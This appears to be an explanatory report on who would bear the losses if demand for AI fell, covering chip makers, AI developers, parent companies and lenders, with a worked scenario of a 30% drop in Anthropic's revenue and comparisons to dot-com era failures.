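The AI industry has not yet been through a real fall in demand, so any account of who would bear the losses is a forecast. People who follow the companies' finances give at least five answers, and they disagree about whether a bust is coming and who would lose money first.

### Chip makers, if new orders stop

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote in November 2025 that Nvidia was the Cisco of the AI boom. Cloud providers that decided to expand more slowly could cut their chip orders sharply, as phone companies cut router orders in 2001, even if AI use kept growing and every developer paid its bills.

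Nvidia also has about $272 billion of its own commitments due by January 2028, according to Ed Zitron's *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026). Zitron's newsletter is hostile to the AI industry, but this figure comes from Nvidia's finance chief. The total may not cover the same things as January's $95 billion, but Nvidia has probably promised to buy far more than it had at the start of the year. The $272 billion equals about 11 months of Nvidia's data-centre sales, at the $75.2 billion a quarter that SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) gave in August.

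AI chip makers often guarantee their chips' future value, according to the US Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, as summarised in *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026). Suppose a small cloud company borrows against its chips, and the chip maker promises the lender that the chips will still fetch $40 million in four years. If they fetch $15 million, the chip maker pays the other $25 million. Used chips would be cheapest during a glut, when few customers would be ordering new ones, so the chip maker would have to pay out on its guarantees while its sales were low.

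Chip makers have one protection that Cisco lacked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have promised capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI for years ahead, so they must keep buying chips for those contracts even if the developers' own customers leave. Dave Vellante, the analyst who wrote the SiliconANGLE article, adds that memory, chip packaging and power are too scarce for anyone to build as much as they want. He thinks the shortage postpones the test of whether the market has overbuilt. Parts were also scarce in 2000, and Cisco responded by ordering too many.

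### Developers, if customers leave

Kahn expects the financial pressure to reach developers first, because their customers can leave within weeks while their bills run for years. OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. By Zitron's count, Microsoft earned about $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, roughly what OpenAI took in from all its customers in the same period. If both figures are right, Microsoft's charges used up roughly all of OpenAI's revenue, and investors paid for everything else.

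But if OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, the companies they owe would bear the rest of the loss, which is what worries Zitron most. OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract. It also provided about $24 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion of AI revenue in the financial year to June 2026.

Zitron adds the developers' commitments to those of the big technology companies and gets more than $4.6 trillion. He does not call this an estimate of losses, and it would overstate them, because one company may use the money it is promised to pay another, and the total counts both payments. If Anthropic owes Google $100 and Google owes a chip maker $80 for machines, the commitments add up to $180. If Anthropic then pays nothing, Google has spent $80 and still has the machines.

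### Parent companies, if they keep paying

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Unlike most companies, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft can take that attitude because their other businesses would cover the loss, as Meta's advertising covered the losses on its headsets. The Fed found that the big cloud providers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year.

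The sums are now much larger than what Meta spent on headsets. Zitron reports that Google has about $924 billion of future purchase commitments, with $213 billion due within 12 months. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of about $129 billion in 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven companies had grown faster than their debt. They total more than $3 trillion, compared with a little over $800 billion of ordinary debt.

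Much of what Google has promised to buy would also serve its search engine, its advertising and its other cloud customers, so a fall in demand for AI would not waste all of it. But if a parent company cut back its AI business when its own profits fell, as Amazon did with its devices business, it would order fewer chips, and the chip makers would bear part of the loss.

### Lenders and late investors

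Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, expects the trouble to start in the bond market. His October essay for Foreign Affairs, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), describes four excesses. Prices are too high, too many people own the shares, companies have invested too much, and they have borrowed too much. If long-term interest rates rise, AI companies will be unable to pay for their expansion and share prices will fall. Sharma (2026), in *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي لن تصمد أمام ارتفاع أسعار الفائدة*, a Financial Times column, repeated that the boom would not withstand higher rates. By August, yields on American government bonds were nearing levels last seen before the 2008 crisis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

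In Sharma's account, shareholders would lose most, including many who never chose to invest in AI. Ten companies, all heavily involved in AI, make up 38.8% of the S&P 500's value. South Korea's stock market, which two memory-chip makers dominate, grew from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion in the summer of 2026. Sharma expects the damage to spread from the United States to Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and then to smaller suppliers. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly the International Monetary Fund's second-ranking official, estimated that a crash on the scale of 2000 would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion.

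Sharma supports his view with a 2018 study by Alina Sorescu and colleagues, which he describes as showing that all of the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries produced major bubbles. The study found bubbles around 73% of the 51 innovations it covered, with larger bubbles around the more radical ones. That supports his general point, but many important technologies arrived without a bubble.

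Lenders also have a growing stake. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023, according to Fan. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in the build-out. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that complex financing makes it harder for investors to see who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

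These totals overstate the danger to lenders, because much of the money went to electricity companies and technology giants that could repay from other income. Higher interest rates would hurt companies such as CoreWeave and Nscale most, and would do less harm to Anthropic, which has raised money mainly by selling shares.

### Nobody, if demand keeps growing

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about its dangers, is optimistic about Anthropic's finances. He points out that the company has spent very little of the money it raised, and he expected its growth to pick up again at the end of 2026. He expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered. Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth forecast also suggests that it has not ordered too much, though Amodei has shares to sell and so has a reason to reassure investors.

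Anthropic's revenue was 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, which supports the optimists. Vellante replies that companies could still cause a bust by building capacity faster than customers will pay for it, even if AI succeeds, as the phone companies did while internet traffic was doubling every year. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that when suppliers fund their own customers, it is hard to tell how much demand would exist without that funding.

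In *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) called himself "surprisingly uncertain" about whether AI is a bubble. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, told him that AI probably is a bubble and that it might also transform productivity.

### A 30% fall in Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's filing gives enough figures to test these answers on one company. Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, and a 30% fall in that revenue would leave about $47 billion. That is about $23 billion less than the $70.7 billion due on its contracts in the 12 months from September 30, before it pays for anything else.

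Staff, marketing and other costs apart from computing came to about $5.6 billion in the third quarter. About $1 billion of that was pay in shares, which uses no cash, judging by the adjusted profit in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The remaining $4.6 billion or so a quarter comes to roughly $18 billion a year, which would raise the shortfall to about $41 billion.

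Anthropic's reserve of about $250 billion could cover a $41 billion shortfall several times over, so a 30% fall would not threaten the company in the first year. Its obligations then rise sharply, totaling $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The table applies the same assumptions to those four and a quarter years and compares the result with revenue that stays at its third-quarter rate.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Revenue stays level | Revenue 30% lower |
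|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $288 billion | $202 billion |
| Contract payments | −$452 billion | −$452 billion |
| Other cash costs | −$76 billion | −$76 billion |
| Shortfall | −$240 billion | −$326 billion |
| Money available at the start | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Left at the end of 2030 | About $10 billion | Nothing; $77 billion short |

If its revenue stopped growing now, Anthropic could just about pay everyone until the end of 2030. It would then owe another $449 billion between 2031 and 2045, with almost nothing in reserve. If revenue fell by 30% and stayed there, the money would run out early in 2030, assuming Anthropic pays in even instalments after September 2027. Amodei has described planning for slow growth, which is milder than either of these cases.

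The result could be better. Revenue may grow before it falls. If it doubled in 2027 and then dropped by 30%, it would still be 40% above today's level. Anthropic could also sell more shares, although at a poor price after a fall in sales. Avoiding $77 billion of its less firm obligations by 2030 would close the gap in the right-hand column.

Anthropic might also rent out computers it did not need, if its contracts allow this. Kahn reported that answering customers' requests cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while computing and infrastructure for research on future models cost $9.7 billion. Anthropic could therefore cut its research and still serve every customer. It would have to pay for the idle machines anyway, so it would save money only by finding someone else to use them. It could easily do that if it alone were in trouble, because rivals would want the capacity.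 If the whole industry were shrinking, everyone would be trying to rent out computers at once, as the phone companies did with their fibre. Anthropic could also lose customers within months if it cut research, since they mostly pay for its newest models.

The result would be worse if it included two other factors. Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion more under computing deals that have no fixed amount, according to the same EconoTimes article, and some of that would fall due by 2030. The company may also have to cut its prices again.

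### What the suppliers would lose

Suppose a developer still owes a cloud provider $100 on a contract. The provider has already bought the computers, and could rent them to other customers for half the price. The developer might pay in full, persuade the provider to let it drop 30% of the capacity, or go bankrupt. In a bankruptcy, the provider can claim the income it lost, along with the other creditors. The table uses an assumed recovery of 36 cents on the dollar, which is what WorldCom's bondholders got.

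| What the developer does | Paid by the developer | Earned from other customers | Total | Total if others pay only a fifth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full | $100 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Drops 30% of the capacity | $70 | $15 | $85 | $76 |
| Goes bankrupt | $18 | $50 | $68 | $49 |

A computing provider does better by renegotiating a struggling developer's contract than by forcing the developer into bankruptcy, especially when there is a glut of computers. A large contract therefore gives the developer some bargaining power. The provider's loss also depends on what other customers would pay for the computers, so it should worry more about several developers failing together than about one failing alone.

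Nvidia sells mainly to cloud providers and has no contract that obliges Anthropic to keep buying computing. It could lose future orders in all three cases, even the one in which the developer pays in full, because a developer whose sales have fallen has no reason to order more capacity. Chip makers' losses would come later than the developer's, after the cloud providers had finished building what they had already promised.

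Other suppliers' losses would depend on what they hold. Nscale could not finish its data centres if lenders stopped believing that Anthropic would pay for them. Broadcom may be holding promises to pay instead of collecting rent, so a bankruptcy could cost it money it had already counted as earned. Amazon would lose more on its shares in Anthropic than on its contract. Losing 32% of the $110 billion contract, as in the third row of the table, would cost it $35 billion, while it values its stake at $238.7 billion. Most of that stake is a paper gain, so the loss would reduce Amazon's reported profit much more than its cash.

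### The same fall inside Google

If Google's AI model, Gemini, had Anthropic's revenue and contracts and that revenue fell by 30%, the $23 billion shortfall in the first year would be about 18% of Alphabet's 2025 operating profit. Meta spent a similar share of its apps' profit on Reality Labs in most years, and its investors mostly tolerated it.

From October 2027 Anthropic's contracts cost an average of $117 billion a year, so the shortfall would grow to about $70 billion a year, or 54% of that profit. Meta's subsidy never went above a third. Google would not go bankrupt, but it would probably slow its spending long before a company like Anthropic ran out of money. Google's shareholders would pay for what it had already ordered, and its suppliers would lose later orders.

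A general fall in demand for AI would also hurt Google in more than one way. Google could lose Gemini sales and rent from Anthropic, and its Anthropic shares could fall in value. Meta's headset losses did not hurt the advertising business that paid for them.

### Which episode each kind of firm resembles

| AI firms | Closest case | What they share | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Dot-coms: Amazon in 2000 | Investors' money covers years of spending ahead of profit | Amazon had no contracts on this scale |
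| AI inside Google and Meta | Smart speakers and the metaverse | Another business pays for the losses | The sums are larger, and AI is part of the main business |
| AI features in office software and phones | 3D TV | Customers buy the product anyway | Each use of AI costs the maker money |
| Nvidia, TSMC and memory makers | Dot-coms: Cisco and JDS Uniphase | Orders depend on how fast customers expand | The biggest customers are very profitable |
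| Oracle, CoreWeave and Nscale | Dot-coms: Global Crossing | They borrow to build capacity | They have signed customers before building |
| Suppliers that lend to developers | Robot vacuums: Picea | A large customer may be unable to pay | A developer would be harder to take over |
| Apps built on another firm's AI model | Smart speakers and the metaverse: Alexa skills and VR studios | The owner of the platform can change the terms | The app can switch to a rival model |

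Anthropic sold its shares before any crash, as Amazon sold its bonds in February 2000, and both companies raised enough money to last several years. But Anthropic's commitments also make it look a little like Webvan, which ordered $1 billion of warehouses for customers it did not yet have. Webvan's order was worth more than 1,200 times its yearly sales at the time, while Anthropic's obligations are worth about 13 times its yearly sales. OpenAI is less like Amazon, because it has not yet sold shares to the public and may still need investors' money when enthusiasm is low.

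If a company adds an AI assistant to software people already pay for and nobody uses it, the company loses its development costs but still sells the software, much like a television maker whose customers ignored 3D. Unlike the television maker, it can also lose money if people use the feature a lot without paying more, because it has to buy computing for every request. Amazon had this problem with the Echo.

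AI chips, unlike Global Crossing's fibre, lose most of their value within a few years as faster ones appear. If CoreWeave or Nscale failed, its lenders would have to sell the chips quickly, and the buyers would benefit for less time than buyers of the fibre did. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

Picea got a brand, patents and a product line from iRobot, and all of them kept their value while the court approved the plan. But much of an AI developer's value lies in researchers who can resign and in models that rivals overtake within months. Regulators could also object to a takeover, as they did when Amazon tried to buy iRobot, and they would have more reason to if Google tried to buy Anthropic, since the two already compete. A supplier owed billions of dollars by a failing developer might therefore prefer to keep the developer going on easier terms than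 to own it.
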